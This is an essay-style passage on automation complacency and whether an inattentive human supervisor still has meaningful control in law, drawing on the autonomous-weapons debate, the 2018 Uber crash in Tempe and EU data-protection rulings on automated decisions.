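# Whether a complacent human supervisor still exercises meaningful control

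## What complacency is, and what the law means by human control

Automation complacency is the habit of checking an automated system less than the situation requires because one assumes it is working correctly. The term became common in aviation, where reliable instruments and autopilots left crews with little to do but watch. It now matters in law too, because many laws and policies allow an automated system to drive a car, sort benefit claims or select military targets on condition that a person controls or oversees it. Those who write such conditions generally expect the supervisor, whose job is to watch, approve or stop the system, to catch its mistakes. A complacent supervisor may be at her post with full power to intervene and still catch nothing because she has stopped looking. No general rule of law determines whether she is still in control.

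### Complacency and its neighbours

Definitions of complacency usually contain three elements: a person monitors an automated system, she monitors it less often or less closely than some standard requires, and performance suffers, typically because she misses a fault or reacts to it late. The standard has to reflect the machine's reliability, since a machine that errs once in a hundred thousand cases needs less scrutiny than one that errs once in ten. Calling a supervisor complacent therefore implies that somebody can say how much checking would have been enough. Reduced checking does no damage until the machine fails, so on a strict reading of the third element, the same conduct becomes complacency only when an accident happens. A law that requires oversight in advance needs a broader definition, in which complacency begins when checking drops below the standard, even if no harm follows.

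Automation bias, which is closely related to complacency, means following a machine's output, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning, despite other available information to the contrary. Psychologists call it an error of commission when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from software although the scan in front of her contradicts it, and an error of omission when a pilot overlooks a falling fuel reading because no alarm sounded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar definition and cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

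Complacency concerns how a person monitors a machine, while automation bias concerns how she uses its output. Writers do not always distinguish the two. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes complacency as a general expectation that the technology will work, and automation bias as blind reliance without active monitoring, which is close to what others mean by complacency. The two are easy to confuse because someone who never looked at the contrary evidence has no reason not to follow the output. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays a central role, and that experts are prone to them as well as novices.

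Complacency differs from both tiredness and wilful neglect. A tired supervisor is less able to pay attention until she rests, whereas a complacent one is wide awake and could look if she thought there was anything to see. A supervisor who wilfully neglects her work knows she ought to check and decides not to, perhaps to leave early. A complacent supervisor has usually made no such decision. She has gradually checked less over months because her checks never found a problem. The boundary between complacency and neglect is not sharp, since she may notice that she no longer reads what she approves and carry on anyway.

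Records seldom show whether a supervisor was careful, tired, idle or complacent, because the log of approvals looks much the same in each case. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the related point that, in safety-critical engineering, a recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted work is correct.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and officials often describe a supervisor's position in relation to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. When a person is in the loop, the system waits for her approval before acting. When she is on the loop, the system acts unless she stops it. When people are out of the loop, they take no part in the cycle.

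DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the vocabulary in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, thinks the idea is no longer useful. One of his objections is that whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on which process is meant. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set speed and distance from the traffic ahead. A motorist who switches it on and steers is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is only managing speed and distance.

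He also objects that the concept sets no qualitative threshold for human involvement, which is the more serious defect for complacency. A supervisor who approves without reading is as much in the loop as one who reads every line. Human Rights Watch ran into the same difficulty in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report on robotic weapons. It defined all three positions, but then classed some weapons with a person on the loop as "fully autonomous" because the supervision is so limited that the weapons are effectively out of the loop.

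The supervisor's position does affect the form complacency takes. In the loop, a complacent supervisor still approves something, so there is a record of who approved it and when. On the loop, she does nothing, and if no fault arises, the record is the same whether she spent the hour watching closely or looking out of the window.

### The phrase "meaningful human control"

The best-known attempt to set a threshold comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each one. The British government had assured Parliament that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on the harm weapons cause, replied in April 2013 that this was too vague to be worth much. It argued that some human always sets the parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough control.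 Its *Killer Robots* (2013) therefore called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The operator and others planning the attack would need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was identified as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A person would have to take a positive step to start the attack. Those who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the result.

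Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit Article 36 with the first use of the phrase "meaningful human control", which by May 2014 was a major theme of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. From early on, its supporters meant it to rule out supervision that exists only on paper. Article 36 (2015) said in a briefing on British policy that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs her to. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, took it as a premise that someone who presses "fire" on a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in any substantive sense. They also noted that over-confidence in a system can bias human judgement. Horowitz and Scharre named three components of meaningful human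 control: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, make effective control possible.

A person can have meaningful control without seeing the target directly. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. He may have only seconds, everything he knows about the target comes from sensors and processors, and computers guide the missile, yet they hold that he has meaningful control. In their account, then, a person can rely on a machine and still have control. The pilot differs from a person who presses the button on cue because he takes in the information and makes a decision based on it.

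The phrase "meaningful human control" has never had a settled meaning. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pointed out that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether humans were to control the attack, the weapon system or only its critical functions. Roff and Moyes saw some merit in this openness because it gave states room to negotiate. Horowitz and Scharre were more worried that the phrase would become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that seemed to solve a problem it had only renamed.

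Horowitz and Scharre describe two schools of thought on what a requirement of meaningful human control would add to the law. The first regards it as a principle of weapon design and use that helps armed forces obey the existing laws of war. The second regards it as a separate requirement, so that a weapon could comply with every existing rule and still be unlawful. Suppose a complacent operator approves a strike without reading the screen, and the strike happens to hit a lawful target without excessive harm to civilians. On the first view, his inattention matters to the extent that it breached an existing duty, such as the duty to take precautions in attack. On the second, the strike may be unlawful whatever the outcome.

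No treaty in force or general law defines "meaningful human control". In November 2026 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### The same question under other names

Lawmakers have also encountered the problem of the nominal supervisor outside the weapons debate, under other names. Two treaties on road traffic, from 1949 and 1968, require drivers to be able to control their vehicles at all times, and *Controlling Humans and Machines* (Smith, 2016) recounts how states came to disagree over whether automated driving satisfies that rule. Data-protection lawyers ask whether there was meaningful human involvement in a decision that a machine prepared, or whether a person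 only passed it on. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that providers, the companies that build such systems or put them on the market, must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. For weapons, the chair of the expert group that did the preparatory work for the November 2026 decision spoke of a requirement of control and human judgement, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

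These rules have different purposes, so a court could not simply apply an interpretation of one to another. But under each, someone has to decide whether having a person present who can intervene is enough.

### Authority, ability and engagement

Smith, an American law professor who works on automated driving, doubts that the word "control" can express anything useful across so many contexts. He writes that when people speak of the control of an automated vehicle, an engineer may picture a circuit of sensors and actuators, a lawyer a grant of authority, and the public a runaway car. It helps to separate three senses of the word when considering the complacent supervisor.

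A supervisor has the authority to intervene when the law or her employer entitles her to reject an output or stop the system. She has the ability to intervene when she has the information, training and time to do so, and a working means of stopping the system. She is engaged when she is attending to what the system does and assessing it.

A person can have some of these without the others. A junior clerk may be entitled to overrule a scoring program but have no access to the data behind the score, so he has authority without any real ability. A technician may know how to halt a production line and see good reason to do so, while company rules reserve the decision for a manager. She is engaged and able but lacks authority. The complacent supervisor has authority and ability but lacks engagement.

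Legal texts differ in which sense of control they adopt, and often do not make the choice explicit. Smith describes an amendment to one of the road-traffic treaties under which, in effect, drivers are still "able to control" their vehicles if they can override the automated systems or switch them off. A driver who is not watching the road could pass this test, and Smith remarks that the ability to control differs from the exercise of control. He also notes that Congress deliberately left "control" undefined in American securities law, and that the regulator later adopted a broad definition based on possessing power, whether or not it is used. Horowitz and Scharre's "informed, conscious decisions", by contrast, require engagement, as does Roff and Moyes's demand for awareness.

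Some legal uses of the word "control" would cover a complacent supervisor, and others would not. Whether the supervisor was in control therefore depends on what the particular rule is for, and whether a person who is able to act but is not paying attention can serve that purpose.

### Negligence and recklessness

Whether the supervisor was in control is a separate question from whether she was at fault. A court might find that she was not exercising control and blame her for that, or find that she had control throughout but excuse her because no ordinary person could have stayed attentive enough.

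Negligence and recklessness are two kinds of legal fault. A person is negligent if they take less care than a reasonable person would, whether or not they notice the risk. They are reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and go ahead without justification. A driver who changes lanes without looking, and so never sees the motorcyclist beside him, is negligent. If he sees the motorcyclist, realises that there may not be room and pulls out anyway to save a few seconds, he is reckless. Legal systems word these tests differently and draw the line between them in different places.

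A complacent supervisor typically believes that there is no risk worth attending to. She can still be found negligent, because negligence depends on what a reasonable supervisor would have done. But her belief makes recklessness hard to prove, unless the evidence shows that she knew she had stopped checking and understood what a missed error could do.

### The supervisor after six months

A single case makes the arguments easier to compare. A woman supervises an automated system whose outputs take effect only when she approves them. She is properly trained and has the authority to reject any output, enough time to read each one, and a button that stops the system. For six months every output is correct, and by the end she is approving them while barely reading them. Then an output is wrong. She would have found the sign of the error on her screen if she had read the page, but she approves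 the output.

She was not rushed, nobody withheld information from her, and she had the power to say no, so the usual excuses do not apply. People in many real workplaces would have a better excuse, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and she had time for this one. Her mistake seems to involve both complacency and automation bias, because she checked too little and then followed an output that the evidence in front of her contradicted. We are not told whether she knew how little she was reading, which bears on whether she was negligent or reckless. We are also not told what the system does. It might rank loan applications, read X-rays or propose targets, and some people will want to answer differently when lives are at stake.

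There are four main positions on how the law should treat a complacent supervisor. On the first, she was in control the whole time because she could have stopped the error, and she is at fault for not doing so. On the second, a person who does not engage with what she approves is not exercising control, whatever her formal powers. On the third, control lies in the whole arrangement of people, machine and organisation, so her lapse is mainly evidence of how well others designed and ran it. On the fourth and most sceptical, lawmakers should stop counting human vigilance as a safeguard and require protections that still work when nobody is paying attention.

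## The view that a complacent supervisor is still in control, and is at fault

On the strictest of the four positions, control is a power. A supervisor has it if she is able and entitled to reject an output or stop the machine, whether or not she does so. A ship's officer who looks at the harbour lights when she should be watching the radar is still in charge of the watch. Nobody has relieved her, the helmsman still follows her orders, and if the ship runs aground, the inquiry will start with her. On this view, a supervisor can be in control without being engaged, but she has a duty to others to stay engaged.

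### A power that goes unused

Ordinary usage gives the view some support. Most people would say that a shareholder with a majority of the votes controls a company even if he never attends a meeting, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission defines control the same way.

A stronger argument concerns duties. Smith notes that legal questions about control often link liability for an event to an obligation that existed before it. A driver has to look out for pedestrians because she controls a car, and she is liable if she hits one because she failed to look. If control ended whenever attention did, careless people would have fewer duties than careful ones. A driver who picked up her phone would no longer control the car, so her duty to look out would end, and picking up the phone could not breach it.

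That is a good reason not to make a person's duties depend on whether she is paying attention. But it doesn't establish what "control" means, because her duty could come from something else, such as her job or her having sat down in the driver's seat. A driver who falls asleep has lost control of her car in an obvious sense, and a court can blame her for losing it. An opponent can therefore accept that the complacent supervisor is at fault and still deny that she was in control.

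Supporters can reply that their opponents' definition of control, which requires attention, is hard to apply. Under that definition, a company legally required to keep its machine under human control would break the law whenever its supervisor's mind wandered, and an inspector would have trouble detecting this. The supervisor's powers are easier to check. An inspector can confirm at any time that the stop button works, that the supervisor may press it without asking anyone, and that her screen shows what she needs to know. But a supervisor who will never press the button also passes this inspection. Supporters rely on blame to address this problem, because a supervisor who is held responsible for the errors she lets through has a reason to look for them.

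### Answerable for an earlier choice

A supervisor who had control may still not be at fault, because she did not know that anything was wrong when the error occurred. Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for a harm only if her actions contributed to it and she understood the situation well enough. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) calls these the causal and epistemic conditions. The complacent supervisor meets the causal condition, since the error took effect through her approval, but she appears to fail the epistemic one.

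Philosophers who write about culpable ignorance deal with this difficulty by looking at what the person did earlier. In the standard analysis, from Holly Smith's 1983 article *Culpable Ignorance*, a person first commits a "benighting act", which leaves her less informed than she should be, and later does something wrong without realising it. A surgeon who skips the training on a new instrument may do his best and still injure the patient, and people blame him for the injury because he skipped the training. Similarly, a driver who is too drunk to judge his speed may not know that he is dangerous, but he knew when he ordered the drinks that he had to drive home.

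Applying this to a supervisor means finding the earlier choice. Picking up a phone is a clear example, because she knows she is doing it and knows she cannot read a message and watch the machine at once. Accepting the job is a weaker example. It let other people rely on her, which explains why she has a duty to attend to the work, but it was not wrong, and she may have had no reason to foresee that she would be skimming pages six months later. It counts for more if her training warned her that this happens to most people. A better example is carrying on as before once she notices that she has stopped reading. By then she knows enough to slow down, ask for different work or tell her manager, so carrying on is a choice for which others can blame her.

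She may never have had such a moment. Gideon Rosen, another American philosopher, argued in 2004 that ignorance is culpable only if it goes back to something the person did while knowing it to be wrong, and that nobody can be confident that such an act occurred in a given case. His argument fits gradual complacency well, because the supervisor may have reduced her checking in small steps, each of which seemed sensible when the last hundred outputs had been correct. Negligence law does not require knowing wrongdoing at any stage, so it is easier to defend the claim that she is legally at fault than the claim that she deserves moral blame.

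### Drivers who leave the driving to the car

Road law already largely treats control as an ability. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic provides that every driver "shall at all times be able to control his vehicle". Another article comes closer to imposing a duty to pay attention, since it requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances so that they can exercise due and proper care.

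The convention's amendment on driver-assistance systems treats the power to override them as enough for control, but Smith points out that it does not require systems that comply with international vehicle regulations to permit an override. The driver of a car with such a system would satisfy the convention without the power that this view treats as essential. A further amendment, in force since 2022, relaxes the requirement of a driver for cars whose automated driving systems meet certain national rules, but not for cars that are only partly automated.

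Partial automation (Level 2) keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver has to monitor it constantly. She is a supervisor on the loop, and the authorities still treat her as a driver. In December 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's partial-automation system, ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what was believed to be the first felony case against a motorist using such a system, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

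Drivers can fail at this task with their eyes on the road. Mikael Ljung Aust, a specialist in driver behaviour at Volvo Cars, tested company employees on a track in cars that alerted them when they looked away. He explained in The Irish Times' *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* that the alerts kept their eyes forward and their hands on the wheel, but almost 30 per cent of them let the car drive straight into an object. Those drivers told him afterwards that they had seen it and trusted the car to deal with it. Each of them could have braked, so on the power view each was in control and at fault. But conduct is harder to call negligent when nearly a third of a group of car-company employees behave that way.

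### The crash in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first fatal collision involving a fully autonomous car. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an automated driving system that steered, braked and changed lanes on pre-mapped routes. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel. Uber required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency.

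The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators reconstructed the last six seconds before the collision from the car's sensor data and a driver-facing camera.

| Seconds before impact | What the car's system did | What Vasquez did |
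|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", the label for unknown objects | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her | Still looking down |
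| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle fully in its path; began a one-second suppression of braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when she steered | Began to steer left, at 39 mph |

The system failed to predict Herzberg's path for two reasons. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

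Uber had left the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, without warning the driver during that second. If the car could by then no longer avoid a collision within the system's braking limit, it would sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on and ideal sensors. The simulated car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

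Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down at the console. She looked down 23 times in the almost three minutes before the crash. On her first lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet that controlled the test equipment, but the tablet's data showed no input from her near the time of the crash. At her plea hearing in 2023, NHPR reported, her lawyers said instead that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Uber's rules forbade phone use at the wheel, so she would have broken them on either account, although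 reading an employer's messages is easier to excuse than watching television.

The NTSB thought an attentive driver would likely have saved Herzberg. The street lights were bright enough and nothing blocked the view. Once the car came out of a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact, an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in their normal field of view. The investigators calculated that the driver could then have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds.

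In *Death By Uber 3*, the human-factors specialist Green objects that such estimates describe drivers, and that people supervising an automated car react more slowly. He cites a simulator study in which drivers responded to a vehicle emerging from the side in about 0.9 seconds, and supervisors of a highly automated car in about 2.4 seconds. A supervisor that slow would have had little or no time to spare in Tempe. Green accepts, however, that Vasquez would have been more likely to avoid the collision if she had been looking at the road. His objection makes it less certain that her inattention caused the death, but it does not show that her inattention was reasonable.

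The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its safety drivers ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency. It also found that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment, and that Arizona's transport department had not supervised automated testing sufficiently. However, the NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and a federal statute bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

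Uber's part in the crash bears directly on complacency. When Vasquez began her training, the company put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record events. In the autumn of 2017 it gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people. Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 drivers breaking its rule on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at recordings of Vasquez. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance at the end of 2017.

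The investigators described her distraction as both deliberate and a typical effect of automation complacency. These descriptions are compatible because, after 73 uneventful trips, complacency probably made looking at a phone feel safe, but she still chose to do it. That choice makes Tempe a strong case for the view that supervisors can be at fault, but a less useful one for judging supervisors who drift into inattention without choosing to.

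### One defendant

Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had a working relationship with Uber, so its prosecutors asked another county to decide on charges. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote in March that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She also recommended an expert analysis of what Vasquez, the person in the driver's seat, "would or should have seen" that night. A court deciding whether Vasquez was negligent would also ask what she should have seen. With Uber cleared, Maricopa County's prosecutors could take the case back and pursue it against her alone.

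Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation from that date and required her to pay restitution for any economic loss to victims. The court left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. According to NHPR, the prosecutor told the judge that the defendant "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

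By pleading guilty to endangerment, Vasquez admitted to a more culpable state of mind than the original charge required, but she was no longer accused of causing a death. Arizona law defines endangerment as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness fits a driver who knows that the car may fail and looks at her phone anyway. But defendants accept pleas to limit what they stand to lose, and because there was no trial, no court decided how much attention the law requires of someone sitting in a self-driving car.

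Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its test programme in Arizona (Fortune, 2019). No criminal court considered Uber's part in her death.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist who studies automation, argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can come to absorb the blame when the system fails, despite having little control over how it behaved. She calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, although the operator protects the technology and the company behind it instead.

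Her argument is a serious objection to the power view because it suggests that companies can produce "control" easily. A company that wants to run an unreliable machine can assign someone to watch it and give her a stop button and a rule against distraction. The machine looks safe as long as she catches its errors, and if she misses one, the company can point to her formal powers and her failure to use them. Vasquez's lawyer, Albert Morrison, made a similar argument at the plea hearing. He said that Uber had failed to take steps open to it, and that a crash was only a matter of time once it put Vasquez in the car without a second employee.

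There is some evidence that people blame humans too readily in these cases. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues had participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one had made an error, participants put more blame on that one, whether human or machine. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. Both erred in the Tempe crash, and the same will be true of most accidents involving complacency, because a complacent supervisor does no harm until the machine goes wrong. If jurors reason like these participants, they may give too little weight to the machine's failure and to the role of the people who built it.

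To study how supervisors judge themselves, Faas and colleagues had 274 people watch ten videos of flights by a delivery drone. When the drone got into difficulty, each participant had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they chose. Participants with one option felt less responsible than the rest, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. It is unclear whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. According to the abstract there was no change, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one option and six.

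The finding gives the power view some support. Participants' sense of responsibility dropped only when they had no real alternative, and a supervisor who can approve or reject an output has one. But people may feel more or less responsible than they are, and the experiment did not measure how outsiders would judge them. Its participants also explained their reasoning after every decision and stayed engaged throughout, so it cannot show how a bored supervisor would judge her own responsibility after six months of correct outputs.

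### Whether sharing the fault answers the objection

Defenders of the view can grant Elish most of what she says about companies and still hold the supervisor responsible, because two parties can both be to blame for the same death. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road, or if Uber had kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The NTSB listed Uber's shortcomings at length and still kept its finding about the driver. Civil courts regularly divide responsibility, as a Florida jury did in 2025 between Tesla and a driver who had been using Autopilot. Morrison himself asked only that Uber share some of the blame, as a reason for a lighter sentence.

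This reply works where the supervisor had a real chance to prevent the harm. Vasquez had a brake, a steering wheel, a clear view and a few seconds to act. Elish's description fits better where the operator could have done nothing useful, for instance if the alarm came too late or the display did not show the fault. Even on the power view, that operator was not in control, because she lacked the ability to prevent the harm. A prosecutor who relied on her job title would be misapplying the power view.

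The objection still applies to what happened after the crash. Fault may be divisible in principle, but in Tempe one person received a criminal sentence, and the company whose failings the NTSB described received none. The power view is therefore fair in practice only where the law can also hold accountable the people who decided how many supervisors to employ and which safeguards to switch off. This does not imply that Vasquez should have gone free.

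It is also unclear whether blame makes supervisors more attentive. Uber threatened to dismiss drivers for using a phone and did so at least nine times in the year before the crash, but Vasquez still looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Supporters can say that the threat was weak because hardly anyone watched the footage. If so, the supervisor's attention depended partly on what her employer did, and a law that applies only to supervisors will improve their attention less than lawmakers expect.

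### What the view implies for the supervisor after six months

On this view, the woman who approved outputs for six months was in control when she approved the wrong one, because she could have rejected it. She was also negligent, since a reasonable supervisor reads what she approves. Taking the post would not make her reckless. A court would need further evidence to find that she was, like that from the phone in Tempe. A message to a colleague in which she joked about approving outputs without reading them would be an example.

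If the supervisor was barely reading the outputs in the fourth month, she was already failing in her duty, and her employer could have disciplined her then even though every output had been correct. The later wrong output made her liable for harm, but it did not make her conduct any worse.

The supervisor's main obligation is therefore to check each output as if it might be wrong, and to avoid anything that would prevent her from checking. Because she can be blamed for an earlier choice, she should also tell her manager when she notices her attention slipping, even though she may not be able to make herself interested in the ten-thousandth correct page.

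The deployer must make sure the supervisor's power to intervene is real. It must give her enough time and information to judge each output, and it must not punish her for stopping the system. It should tell her plainly what she is answerable for and warn her that she will be tempted to check less after a long run of correct outputs. A deployer that collects evidence of inattention and ignores it, as Uber did with its camera footage, is also at fault. Under the power view alone, though, the deployer has put a person in control once she has the means to intervene. Any duty to keep her attentive must come from another rule, such as an employer's general duty to operate safely.

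The provider must give the supervisor a way to stop the system in the time available, and must be honest about what the system cannot do. If the system relies on her to catch a particular kind of error, the provider must show her the signs of that error early enough for her to act. The alert in the Tempe car sounded a fifth of a second before impact, too late to help even a driver who was watching.

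## The view that a person who does not engage is not exercising control

The second position holds that a supervisor controls a machine's output only if she considers it and decides whether it should take effect. Its starting point is that lawmakers who require a person to approve an output usually want that person to assess it first. Suppose a welfare office's program recommends stopping a family's payments, and an official signs the recommendation without reading it. The outcome for the family is the same as if the program had stopped the payments itself. The official could have rejected the recommendation, but his power to do so made no difference to the decision.

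A supervisor can exercise control without disagreeing with the machine. A doctor who studies a scan and reaches the same diagnosis as the software has exercised control, even though her work changed nothing, because she would probably have objected if the scan had shown something else. A complacent supervisor would have approved either way, so her approval is no evidence that the output is right.

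### When a person's answer makes a difference

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the theory of computation to describe when a person affects a result. They model the machine as a program that pauses at certain points to consult the person, who serves as an outside source of answers, which theorists call an oracle. A consultation is a "real query" only if the person's answer can change which outputs are possible, and halting the program does not count as an output.

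Their example is a route planner. If it proposes one route for the driver to accept or refuse, it makes no real query, and they call her role trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes and she picks one, it makes one real query, at the end. If it plans the journey with her in stages, asking when she wants to leave and how often she wants to stop, it makes many real queries.

A supervisor who can only approve or reject is therefore a trivial monitor in this model, however carefully she reads. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a bad output can still be a crucial safety role, but they expect automation bias, fatigue and lack of courage to be particular risks. Complacency removes all the value of the role. Let *m(x)* be the system's output in case *x*. An attentive supervisor's answer, "approve" or "stop", depends on both *x* and *m(x)*. A supervisor who approves everything gives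 the same answer in every case, so the result is always *m(x)*, as it would be without her.

Defenders of the power view would reply that the supervisor could have answered differently. Both sides can agree on that, but they disagree about whether a legal requirement of control concerns what she could do or what she does. The law on automated decisions about individuals has dealt with this question at greatest length.

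### "Based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Denial of child benefit is an example. European regulators interpret the article as a general prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

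Under the regulators' joint guidance on the article, revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the prohibition on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee confirm every result and claiming that a human decided. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidance requires meaningful oversight, rather than a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should consider all the relevant data.

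On the power view, a reviewer needs only authority and competence. The duty to consider the data adds a requirement that a reviewer who never opens the file cannot meet. The regulators were mainly concerned with organisations that pretend to involve a human, and did not discuss a conscientious reviewer who gradually stops reading. But once she routinely approves everything, their example also applies to her.

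### Uber, Ola and SCHUFA

Dutch judges have applied the test to a team of reviewers at Uber. The company had deactivated several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and said that employees in its risk team had examined the cases first. A district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that decision on 4 April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, because the company had produced too little evidence of what they did or how qualified they were to do it.

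Although people with the power to decide had been involved, the court expected the company to prove that their involvement was real. It did not find that any particular employee had failed to pay attention, so the ruling supports requiring evidence of genuine review more directly than it supports a theory about the reviewer's state of mind.

On the same day, the court ruled on a claim by drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. It treated Ola's fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles, which influenced how rides were allocated, as automated decision-making, so drivers were entitled to information about it. Because the scores themselves affected people's work, the case is little evidence about reviewers who stop looking. It shows that judges may place the decision at an earlier stage than the company does.

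On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the borrower could not get an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank would not have one to give.

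This test depends on how much weight the lender gives the score, regardless of how carefully an officer reviews the application. A loan officer might study an application for an hour and still refuse it because the bank's policy forbids him to depart from the score. A complacent colleague might refuse it without opening the file. The borrower is no better off with the first officer, who lacks authority, than with the second, who does not engage. In both cases the lender draws strongly on the score, so Article 22 is likely to apply.

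The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor want those changes clarified to make them "meaningful and legally sound", according to the EDPB's *115th Plenary meeting*.

### Two tests in one British statute

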